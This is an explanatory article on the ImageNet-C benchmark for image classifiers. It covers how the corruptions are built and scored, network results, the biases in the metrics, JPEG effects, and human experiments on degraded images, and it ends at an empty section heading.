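# ImageNet-C and the gap between human and machine vision on corrupted images

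## Why test an image classifier on degraded pictures?

ImageNet-C is a collection of degraded photographs for testing image classifiers, the programs that name the object in a picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it for their 2019 paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, by applying noise, blur, fog, compression and other damage to photographs from ImageNet, the field's standard collection. By 2015, classifiers had passed a published human score on the undamaged photographs. Classifiers did much worse on the damaged ones, which Hendrycks and Dietterich expected people to recognise without much trouble.

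A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each of which holds three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. A classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for every class on a fixed list, then returns the class with the highest score. It normally has to return one of its classes, so a classifier with 1,000 classes still returns one of them when given a picture of pure static.

### ImageNet and its two error rates

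In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) counted 14,197,122 images in all of ImageNet, sorted under 21,841 concepts. Most research uses a much smaller subset, which the organisers of an annual competition settled on in 2012. Researchers now usually mean this subset when they write "ImageNet". Its 1,000 classes include bananas, mosques and tow trucks, as well as 120 breeds of dog, with the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier as separate classes. The organisers gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and search engines, then paid online workers to confirm that each one showed the intended object.

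The images come in three sets. Researchers fit a classifier to the training set of 1,281,167 images and measure its performance on the validation set, which has 50,000 images with public labels, 50 for each class. The test set has a further 100,000 images, whose labels the organisers kept secret so that they could score competitors' answers on their own server. ImageNet-C consists of altered copies of the validation images.

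Top-1 error is the share of images for which the classifier's first choice differs from the label. Top-5 error allows five guesses and counts an image as wrong only when all five miss:

$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} d_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, and $d_{ij}$ is 0 if guess $j$ for image $i$ matches the label and 1 otherwise. If any of the five guesses is correct, the minimum is 0 and the image adds nothing to the error.

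The extra guesses make up for a weakness in the labels. Each image has only one label, although many photographs show several things, so a classifier that answers "dining table" for a picture labelled "plate" may not be wrong. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), top-1 accuracy falls by more than 10% on images with several objects, and for nearly a third of those images human annotators chose a different main object from the one in the label. For the relabelling in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), human raters reviewed 24,889 of the 50,000 validation images, because at least one model's prediction for each differed from the original label. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) points out that some images have no correct label at all. ImageNet-C keeps the original labels and uses top-1 error, so it has the same faults, and a classifier could reach zero error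 only by matching the wrong labels too.

### The networks and how researchers train them

Nearly all classifiers in this field are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations that depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce the error on the training images.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, often only three pixels wide. Filters in the first layer respond to local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these responses into patterns that cover larger parts of an object. AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the competition in 2012, had 60 million weights, and ImageNet-C scores other models relative to it. Beyond a certain depth, plain networks got worse even on their own training images, although more layers should allow more complex patterns. In *Deep Residual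 Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) solved this problem with shortcuts that add the input of a group of layers to its output, so the group only has to learn a correction to its input. They called these networks ResNets and trained versions with up to 152 layers on ImageNet. Vision transformers, a later design, cut the image into square patches and compute at every layer how much each patch should draw on every other patch, near or far.

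Researchers usually start with a pre-trained network, which has already been trained on a large, general collection of images, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set for a particular purpose. For example, Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, took networks pre-trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, replaced the last layer with one that had ten outputs, and trained that layer to tell ten breeds of dog apart. They then fine-tuned copies of the networks on noisy or blurred pictures of the same breeds.

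Augmentation means altering the training images so that the network learns to ignore the alterations. The standard recipe for ResNets crops a random square from each photograph, mirrors some of the squares from left to right, and shifts the colours a little. A network trained this way gives much the same answer whether a dog faces left or right, but the recipe does not add noise, fog or blur.

### The human score that networks passed

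In 2010, before deep networks entered the competition, the winner had a top-5 error of 28.2%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The table shows later results, along with two human results.

| Entrant | Year | Top-5 error | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 16.4% | 100,000 |
| Second human annotator | 2014 | 12.0% | 258 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 6.7% | 100,000 |
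| First human annotator | 2014 | 5.1% | 1,500 |
| PReLU-net | 2015 | 4.94% | 100,000 |
| BN-Inception | 2015 | 4.82% | 100,000 |
| ResNet | 2015 | 3.57% | 100,000 |

People usually compare an error rate of 5.1% for humans with 3.57% for ResNet. ResNet was the third system to beat the human figure, although *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits it with being the first. The same Microsoft team had already beaten it in February 2015, when *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%. Each of the team's results came from combining the outputs of six networks. The best single ResNet had an error rate of 4.49% on the validation images.

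The 5.1% error rate comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues used two annotators who practised first, because they had found that untrained people did badly at the task, mostly through not knowing which classes existed. A web interface written by Karpathy, a co-author, showed each test image beside the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example photographs per class, and the annotator picked five classes. The first annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, at about one a minute. The second practised on only 100, labelled 258, and got 12.0% of them wrong.

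This is weak evidence for a claim about human vision. Even for the first annotator alone, the 5.1% error rate comes from a sample of 1,500 images and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.0% to 6.2%, so the 4.94% of February 2015 was statistically tied with it. ResNet's 3.57% is below that range, but it would not clearly have beaten two people working together. On the 204 images that both annotators labelled, they were both wrong on only 2.4%. That figure favours the humans because it assumes that the pair would always settle on the better answer.

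The kinds of mistake matter more than the totals. Russakovsky and colleagues sorted the first annotator's errors by hand and attributed 37% to fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and another 24% to classes the annotator had not thought of. So about three in five errors came from not knowing the class list or the names well enough. GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, made few errors of that sort, but 21% of its errors involved objects that were small or thin in the picture, compared with none of the annotator's.

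Thirteen of the images that GoogLeNet got wrong, or 13%, had been through a photo filter that changed the contrast or the colours. Only one of the annotator's errors involved a filtered photograph, and the researchers did not blame the filter for it. The count is small, and some filtered photographs would be among the errors by chance, but the result was an early sign of the weakness that ImageNet-C later measured. Russakovsky and colleagues listed filters among the problems they expected to be relatively easy to remove.

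Kaiming He and colleagues, who first claimed to have passed the human score, wrote that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general. They noted that machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects that people recognise easily. These caveats have been repeated less widely than the word "superhuman".

The 5.1% is a top-5 figure, and top-1 error is much higher. The single 152-layer ResNet with 4.49% top-5 error had 19.38% top-1 error on the same images. A line at 5.1% on a chart of ImageNet-C results would therefore not show human performance. Comparing models with people on corrupted images requires separate experiments with an easier list of classes.

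### Inside and outside the training distribution

The organisers of the competition collected the validation and test images with the same search method and divided them at random. They had gathered the training images in the same way. A classifier thus meets, in the test, the same sort of photograph that it met in training, with similar framing, lighting and sharpness. Researchers call this in-distribution testing. The quantity that they estimate is

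$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

or in words, the probability that the classifier $f$ returns the correct label $y$ for an image $x$, when image and label come from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that also supplied the training data. Clean error, the share of uncorrupted test images that the classifier labels wrongly, is one minus this probability.

Out-of-distribution images differ in kind from the training data. Examples include sketches of objects that appear only in photographs in the training set, and photographs taken through a dirty lens. Training does not directly ensure that a network will classify such images well, because it tunes the weights to the statistics of one collection. Dodge and Karam observe that poor performance is unsurprising when the test images have very different statistics.

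Cameras produce degraded images all the time. Sensors add noise in low light, a moving camera blurs the picture, and data lost in transmission leaves gaps. A classifier in a car or a security camera has to handle these images. Speech recognition researchers had long tested their systems against street noise and background chatter. But Hendrycks and Dietterich complained that in computer vision, "robustness" had come to mean almost exclusively resistance to deliberate attack.

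### Average case and worst case

A corruption, in the sense used for ImageNet-C, is a change to an image that nobody has designed to fool a particular classifier. Fog is the same fog whichever network looks at it. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy on images altered by each corruption in a set $C$, with common corruptions weighted more than rare ones. If $C$ held only fog and noise, equally common, and a classifier correctly labeled 70% of foggy pictures and 30% of noisy ones, its corruption robustness would be 50%. The result depends heavily on $C$, and nobody has a complete list of what can happen to a photograph or reliable figures for how often each thing happens. ImageNet-C uses 15 types of corruption, each at five levels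 of strength, in place of a complete list.

Adversarial robustness concerns an opponent. An attacker who can study or query the classifier looks for a small change to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, that produces a wrong answer. The usual formula is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\;\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the change that the attacker adds, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size, and $b$ is a small budget that it must not exceed. The minimum takes the place of the average. If a single permitted $\delta$ brings accuracy down to 5%, the score is 5%, however harmless all the others are. (Read literally, the formula applies one $\delta$ to every image. In practice attackers usually compute a new one for each picture, which makes the test harder still.)

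A training method can make a network more robust to common corruptions even if it fails against adversarial attacks. Attackers had already found a way around Adversarial Logit Pairing, a training method meant to defend against adversarial images, when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it on ordinary disturbances such as slight noise and small shifts of the picture. It still made the network's answers substantially more stable under those disturbances. The average over common corruptions is the more relevant number for a system that works outdoors and faces no attackers, but a good average does not protect a system when someone gains from a wrong answer.

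Neither quantity follows from clean accuracy. Gaussian noise shifts every pixel up or down by a random amount. When it is added to a photograph of a golden retriever, the fine grain of the coat disappears before the outline of the head and the set of the ears. A network could classify the clean photograph correctly from either the coat or the outline and get the same score, but under noise only the outline is still useful. Dodge and Karam showed volunteers distorted pictures of dogs. For some of these pictures, at least 90% of the volunteers chose the right breed while VGG16, a widely used convolutional network, got it wrong, so the distortion had not destroyed the information needed to identify the breed.

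## How is ImageNet-C built and scored, and what did it show?

Several groups had tested networks on degraded photographs before 2018, but each chose its own distortions. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) used ten photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and five distortions: two kinds of compression, noise, blur and contrast changes. A later group that chose a stronger blur or a different kind of noise could not compare its results with these, and anyone with a new method could report only the distortions it handled well. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C as a fixed set of corruptions partly to prevent both problems.

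### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption in four families. A program applies each type to the ImageNet validation photographs at five severities, producing 75 altered versions of each photograph and 3.75 million images in all. The last column of the table gives AlexNet's top-1 error for each type, averaged over the five severities. AlexNet's error is 43.5% on clean photographs.

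| Corruption | Family | What it imitates | AlexNet's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Noise | Grain in low light | 88.6% |
| Shot noise | Noise | Random variation caused by light arriving in discrete particles | 89.4% |
| Impulse noise | Noise | Stray coloured pixels from bit errors | 92.3% |
| Defocus blur | Blur | A lens out of focus | 82.0% |
| Frosted glass blur | Blur | A view through frosted glass | 82.6% |
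| Motion blur | Blur | A camera moving quickly | 78.6% |
| Zoom blur | Blur | A camera moving rapidly towards the object | 79.8% |
| Snow | Weather | Falling snow in front of the object | 86.7% |
| Frost | Weather | Ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7% |
| Fog | Weather | Fog around the object | 81.9% |
| Brightness | Weather | Changes in daylight | 56.5% |
| Contrast | Digital | Differences in lighting and in the object's colour | 85.3% |
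| Elastic transformation | Digital | Stretching and squeezing of small regions | 64.6% |
| Pixelation | Digital | Enlargement of a low-resolution picture | 71.8% |
| JPEG compression | Digital | Artefacts of a file format that discards detail | 60.7% |

Real fog differs from one picture to the next even when it is equally thick, so the program generates a new fog pattern for each photograph. It uses the diamond-square algorithm, which builds a cloudy texture by repeatedly subdividing a grid and adding random offsets. Other corruptions also vary randomly where possible. Each image in the set has only one of the 15 corruptions.

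Severity levels aren't comparable across corruptions. Severity 3 means a moderate amount of a given corruption, but AlexNet makes far fewer errors on images with a typical brightness change than on images with typical impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted the severities to range from changes that hardly matter to changes that nearly destroy the picture. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representations of images, leaves out severity 5 because it changed the images too drastically.

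ImageNet-C also departs from its creators' definition of corruption robustness, which gives common corruptions more weight than rare ones. Its average weights all 15 corruption types equally. Three of them are noise on individual pixels, so a method that suppresses only this kind of noise improves a fifth of the scores in the average.

Smaller editions exist for quick experiments. One of them, CIFAR-10-C, applies the corruptions to CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel-wide pictures in ten classes. However, the first version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), reported that results on pictures this small did not predict robustness on larger ones.

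### What a network may train on

ImageNet-C is supposed to measure how well a classifier copes with corruptions that are new to it. A network trained on thousands of foggy pictures may do well on fog and still fail on an unfamiliar corruption. In 2018 Hendrycks and Dietterich said that networks should not train on any of the 75 corruptions in the test. In the published version, they only discouraged such training and asked researchers to state clearly whether they had done it.

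Researchers still need corrupted images on which to choose between versions of a method. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four more types for this purpose, one per family:

- speckle noise, which tends to be larger where a pixel is brighter
- Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood
- spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens
- saturate, which makes the colours stronger or weaker, as photo editing often does

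The rule leaves a good deal to the researcher's judgement. It permits training with uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by an amount drawn evenly from a fixed range, although the test includes Gaussian noise, which differs only in how often large shifts occur. It also permits tuning a method on Gaussian blur, which is close to the defocus blur in the test. Two networks can therefore both meet the rule even if one was trained or tuned on corruptions much more like those in the test.

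### Corruption error and relative corruption error

The simplest score would be the average error over all 75 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead divide by AlexNet's errors, so that hard corruptions such as snow do not dominate easy ones such as brightness. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error for that type is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

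The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c^f$$

Researchers give both as percentages. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

A classifier that makes few errors on clean images has an advantage on this score. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. The first falls from 80% accuracy on the usual test images to 75% on altered ones, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. The second model gets more of the altered images right, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for the first. Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust.

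To capture this, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative corruption error, which counts only the rise in error from clean to corrupted images:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

Relative mCE is the average of this ratio over the 15 types.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. ResNet-50, the 50-layer version of the ResNet, has a clean error of 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Suppose that on some corruption their errors, averaged over the severities, are 62% and 80%. (The clean errors are real and the corrupted ones invented.) Then

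$$\text{CE} = \frac{62}{80} = 77.5\%$$

$$\text{Relative CE} = \frac{62-23.9}{80-43.5} = \frac{38.1}{36.5} \approx 104\%$$

ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on the corrupted images, so its corruption error is below 100%. But corruption raised ResNet-50's error by 38.1 points and AlexNet's by only 36.5, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is above 100%.

ResNet-50's error is 19.6 points lower than AlexNet's on clean photographs and 18 points lower on corrupted ones. To match AlexNet on relative corruption error, it would have to keep the full 19.6-point lead, which means a corrupted error of 60.4%. If its corrupted error is between 60.4% and 80%, it is better than AlexNet by corruption error but worse by relative corruption error.

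### From AlexNet to ResNeXt

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks that had trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. The table gives their results in percent.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
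| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7 while relative mCE rose to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that higher accuracy on clean images explained most of the improvement in mCE, and that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed". In a caption, they suggested that it had even declined.

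The raw errors are easier to interpret than the ratios. AlexNet's errors in the table of corruptions average 79%. Multiplying each of them by ResNet-50's corruption error for the same type gives an average of about 61% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's accuracy therefore fell from 76% on clean photographs to about 39% on corrupted ones, while AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 21%. ResNet-50 made far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on the corrupted photographs, but its accuracy dropped by slightly more percentage points.

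ResNet-50's relative corruption error averaged 105.0 but varied widely between corruptions. It was 62 for brightness and 79 for fog, clear progress even on this stricter measure, but 146 for elastic transformation and 132 for JPEG compression. Some of these high figures come from small denominators. JPEG compression raised AlexNet's error by only 17.2 points, so ResNet-50 reached 132 with a rise only about 5.5 points larger. On Gaussian noise, which raised AlexNet's error by 45.1 points, the same 5.5-point difference would have given about 112.

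The bottom four rows of the table conflict with the conclusion that robustness did not improve. DenseNets feed each layer the outputs of many earlier layers, and ResNeXts split each block of layers into parallel paths and add up the results. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but does better on both corruption scores. ResNeXt-50 improves on ResNet-50 by one point on clean images and by 8.5 points in mCE. Clean accuracy cannot explain these gaps, and ResNeXt-101 lost about a fifth less to corruption than AlexNet did, as measured by relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich highlighted these results themselves and expected wider and deeper networks to gain more.

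Even within the older designs, clean error was an imperfect guide to performance on corrupted images. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 differ by less than a point on clean photographs but by almost nine in mCE. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be very small, did better than AlexNet on clean images but worse on corrupted ones. The finding that "robustness in itself" had barely changed is therefore best taken as a comparison of AlexNet with the ResNets, since it does not hold for everything in the paper.

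ResNeXt-101 still failed often. Its scores imply an error of roughly 49% on the corrupted images, more than twice its clean error of 21.0%.

### Changes that helped and changes that did not

Networks that process an image at several scales at once also did well. A Multigrid network keeps coarse and fine versions of the image in every layer, instead of reaching the coarse view only in its later layers. This may let it use an object's overall shape to discount noise in the detail. Multigrid had an mCE of 73.3, and MSDNet, another multiscale design, had 73.6. Both had a clean error of 24.6%, slightly worse than ResNet-50's, so their advantage did not come from higher accuracy on uncorrupted images.

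Another improvement came from processing images before the network receives them. Contrast limited adaptive histogram equalisation spreads out the brightness values within each small region of an image, while limiting how much it amplifies contrast. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images processed this way for five passes through the training set. Its mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5 and its clean error from 23.87% to 23.55%. They give no result for five more passes without the processing, so some of this modest gain may come from the additional training. Training on photographs redrawn in the style of other pictures had a larger effect, lowering ResNet-50's mCE to 69.3.

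Several plausible ways to improve robustness failed. Removing noise from the images first raised the average error (mCE) from 76.7 to 82.1. The noise filter was meant to leave clean images nearly unchanged, but it probably smoothed away fine detail in images without noise. It helped on three corruptions, but its losses on the others outweighed those gains. Small networks were no more robust than large ones; two compact CondenseNets scored 80.8 and 84.6. Averaging a ResNet-50's predictions over ten crops of each image raised its accuracy but did not improve robustness beyond that gain.

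The noise filter's results are a good reason to test on varied corruptions, because a test on noisy images alone would have suggested that the filter worked.

### Stability on ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich published a second set, ImageNet-P, which tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same when a picture changes very slightly. They made sequences of more than 30 frames from each validation photograph, using ten kinds of small change. In one kind, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. In others it tilts, rotates, changes size or brightens, and each frame still shows the object clearly.

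The flip probability is the share of steps at which the classifier's first choice changes. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, in which the first choice changes $k_1, k_2, \dots, k_m$ times,

$$\text{flip probability}=\frac{k_1+k_2+\dots+k_m}{m(n-1)}$$

The denominator of the flip probability is the total number of steps. In noise sequences, each frame is compared with the clean first frame, because noisy frames do not follow from one another. A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten kinds of change.

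On the sequences that resize the image, ResNet-18's top prediction changed at 15.6% of the steps, or four or five times over 30 steps showing the same object. The mean flip rate was 58.0% for ResNet-50 and 43.2% for ResNeXt-101.

These figures measure how stable a network's predictions are, not whether they are correct. The formula does not use labels, so a network that gives the same wrong answer to every frame has a perfect flip probability of zero. A change that improves mCE can also do little for stability. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the values passing through a network, lowered VGG-19's mCE from 88.9 to 81.6 but its mean flip rate only from 66.9 to 65.1.

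### The bias of relative mCE towards weak classifiers

A classifier that labels every picture "banana" has an error of 99.9% on ImageNet, whether the pictures are clean or corrupted. Because corruption doesn't raise its error, its relative mCE is zero, the same score as a perfectly robust network. Real networks can benefit from a weaker form of this effect. A network that starts at 56.5% accuracy can lose at most 56.5 points, while one that starts at 76.1% can lose more.

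Relative corruption error can make a more accurate classifier look worse, as the published results for impulse noise show. AlexNet loses most of its accuracy on these pictures, falling to 7.7%. ResNet-50's accuracy is about 23%, roughly three times as high, yet its relative corruption error is 107, worse than AlexNet's baseline of 100, because it started with higher accuracy on clean pictures and lost more of it. Most people choosing a classifier for noisy pictures would still take ResNet-50.

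*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) describes another benchmark's score, the ratio of corrupted accuracy to clean accuracy. Using the averages above, AlexNet keeps 37% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 51%. The claim that robustness had barely changed thus depends on subtracting the accuracies, since dividing them shows substantial progress with the same data.

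Neither subtraction nor division is a neutral way to measure a drop in accuracy. Falls from 20% to 10% and from 80% to 70% are equal by subtraction, but by division the first is a loss of half and the second a loss of an eighth. A classifier that always answers "banana" gets a perfect score by either method, because its accuracy doesn't change when the images are corrupted. Taori and colleagues instead compare each model's accuracy with that expected of ordinary models that do equally well on clean images, a measure they call effective robustness. A relative score should at least be reported with the clean error, as Hendrycks and Dietterich did in their tables.

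### AlexNet as the measuring stick

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives more weight to the corruptions that AlexNet handled best. One percentage point of error on brightness changes a network's corruption error by 1/56.5, while one point on impulse noise changes it by only 1/92.3.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors can change how networks rank. For example, on a test with only these two corruptions, network A could have errors of 40% on brightness and 90% on impulse noise, and network B 50% and 78%. B has the lower average error, at 64% against 65%. But A has the lower mCE, at about 84 against 86.5, because its ten-point advantage is on brightness, which has the smaller divisor. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would work, even a flat 100%, which turns mCE into an ordinary average of the errors.

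*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) and *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) both report an "mCE" that isn't divided by AlexNet's errors. The second paper also averages over 19 corruptions instead of 15, because it includes the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich had set aside for tuning. The same ResNet-50 predictions give an mCE of 76.7 with AlexNet as the baseline and about 61 without it, so comparing the two numbers directly would wrongly suggest an improvement of about 16 points.

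Results vary between laboratories even when they use the same formula. In the notes to the dataset, Hendrycks and Dietterich list ResNet-50 at 76.7 but mention that Lopes and colleagues obtained 80.6 with their own ResNet-50. Lopes and colleagues' training method reached 74.3, an improvement of 2.4 points on the listed baseline and 6.3 on their own. Small differences on a leaderboard can come from the starting network, so a method's gain is more informative when the same group trained the network with and without it.

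### Corruptions saved as JPEG files

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs. JPEG compression makes files smaller by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice. Each image in the Gaussian noise folder has therefore had noise added and then been compressed.

In the initial experiments for *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, lowering the JPEG quality setting from 100 to 20 had no significant effect on networks' accuracy, but the photographs were otherwise clean. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) compared ImageNet-C's released JPEG files with images that their program corrupted in memory and passed to the network without saving. They used two copies of Inception v3, a convolutional network, one with ordinary training and one trained on images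 with Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary training, in memory | Ordinary training, JPEG files | Noise training, in memory | Noise training, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 36.6 | 67.5 | 40.3 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 34.7 | 66.4 | 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 31.1 | 43.4 | 32.9 |
| Frosted glass blur | 26.4 | 19.3 | 39.4 | 29.8 |

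All the accuracies are lower on the JPEG files than on images kept in memory, but the size of the drop depends on the network. Training on noise improved accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27.2 points in memory but by only 3.7 points on the files. The first result would lead a researcher to conclude that the training had worked very well, and the second that it had done little.

At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 57% on images corrupted in memory but 10% on the compressed files. In one example from Ford and colleagues, the network labelled a picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence afterwards. They attribute the drop in accuracy to compression artefacts that they say people find hard to spot. Compression probably affected the network so much because it had adapted closely to noise that is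 independent from pixel to pixel, and compression changes that pattern.

The format can determine whether a side effect shows up. On the strongest fog, training on noise lowered the network's accuracy by 11.4 points in memory, from 51.0% to 39.6%. On the files, the drop was only 2.5 points, because the ordinary network had already lost accuracy to compression. Ford and colleagues could not run three of the corruptions in memory, so their overall averages for the two formats cover different sets of corruptions and are not comparable. The results for single corruptions are comparable, but they come from one network design, and the effect on others may be larger or smaller.

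In their notes, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer the JPEG files because everyone then tests on identical images. A program that corrupts pictures in memory draws new random noise on each run unless the researcher fixes the random seed. Their preference is reasonable, and combining noise with compression is realistic, since many cameras save noisy pictures as JPEGs. But the Gaussian noise score then reflects both noise and compression, and results computed in memory are not directly comparable with results from the files.

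### Were the classifiers "decidedly subhuman"?

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from the flat relative scores that "superhuman" classifiers were "decidedly subhuman", and people often cite the paper for this conclusion. In the 2018 version, they argue that robustness had stayed close to AlexNet's level and was "therefore below human-level". This follows only if corruption harms human recognition less than it harmed AlexNet's.

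Hendrycks and Dietterich did not show ImageNet-C to human subjects in either version of the paper, so they did not test the premise that people handle its corruptions easily. They rely on everyday experience, such as how easily people handle a new Instagram filter, and on earlier experiments that compared people with networks. Dodge and Karam's experiment, for example, covered noise and blur on images of ten dog breeds. People may handle snow, frost and pixelation just as easily, but that is an extrapolation.

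A human mCE would be hard to obtain because it requires measuring a person's top-1 error across 1,000 classes, on both clean photographs and all 75 corruptions. The careful annotator who set the 5.1% record labeled about one image a minute. At that speed, labeling just 100 pictures for each corruption would take 125 hours, and many of the errors would still come from not knowing the names of dog breeds.

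"Superhuman" here describes a network's top-5 error on clean photographs, while "subhuman" describes how far its top-1 error rises under corruption, so the same network could be both.

Corruption raised ResNet-50's error by about 37 points on average, so people would be more robust by the relative measure if their own error rose by less than that. It very likely would for mild fog or a change of brightness. This is much less certain at severity 5, where some pictures may be unrecognisable to anyone.

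## How well do people recognise degraded images?

Hendrycks and Dietterich had only a few human experiments to draw on when they wrote that people handle corruption easily. Dodge and Karam posted their comparison of people and networks on distorted images of dogs in May 2017. In June, a group led from the University of Tübingen posted *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), which reports tests of people on images with noise, low contrast and other changes. Both groups published further experiments by the end of 2018, the year ImageNet-C first appeared. Both chose their own distortions, so none of these results is a human score on ImageNet-C.

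### Ten breeds of dog with no time limit

Dodge and Karam recruited 15 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They discarded one person's data because that person got only 8% of the clean pictures right. Participants began by browsing 25 clean photographs of each breed and could look at these again during the test, so they didn't have to remember what each breed looked like. They could view each picture for as long as they liked, and typically spent about six seconds on a clean one. Their average accuracy on clean photographs was 92.9%.

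The noise had a standard deviation of up to 200, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 255. Dodge and Karam chose such strong noise because people in a trial run still did well at 100. On the distorted pictures, people were far more accurate than the three networks, even when the networks had been fine-tuned on noise or blur. People's accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise, while the networks' accuracy fell faster with noise.

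The fine-tuned networks had only 250 training photographs, which is very few for networks of this size. In later experiments, the Tübingen group trained networks on a much larger number of distorted pictures, and these networks beat people on the distortions used in training. Dodge and Karam's result is therefore better explained by the small training set than by any limit of the networks.

Their test procedure may also have favoured people. They showed each photograph at its strongest distortion first. If the person answered correctly, they credited that person with all the weaker levels, and if not, they showed a clearer version later. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would be right 10% of the time at the strongest level, but would be right at least once in five tries for 41% of the photographs. The networks took the same test, but a network that gives the same breed for every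 distorted picture gains nothing from extra tries. Under strong distortion, the networks without fine-tuning mostly gave one or two breeds. The procedure probably exaggerates the human lead at the weaker levels, though not at the strongest.

### A tenth of a second

People who look at a picture for six seconds can move their eyes around it and reconsider. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) removed this advantage by showing each picture for 100 milliseconds, which is too short for an eye movement. They tested eight people in a laboratory on eight easy categories, such as butterflies, elephants and flamingos. The participants classified 99.3% of clean pictures correctly.

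People still did far better on noise and blur than networks trained only on clean pictures. Networks fine-tuned on distorted pictures did almost as well as people at most levels of distortion and fell behind only at the strongest. This gap is much narrower than in the dog experiment, but we can't attribute the whole difference to the shorter viewing time, because the categories changed too. Dodge and Karam point out that easy categories also help the networks, which might recognise some of these animals by colour alone.

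### The 16-category task

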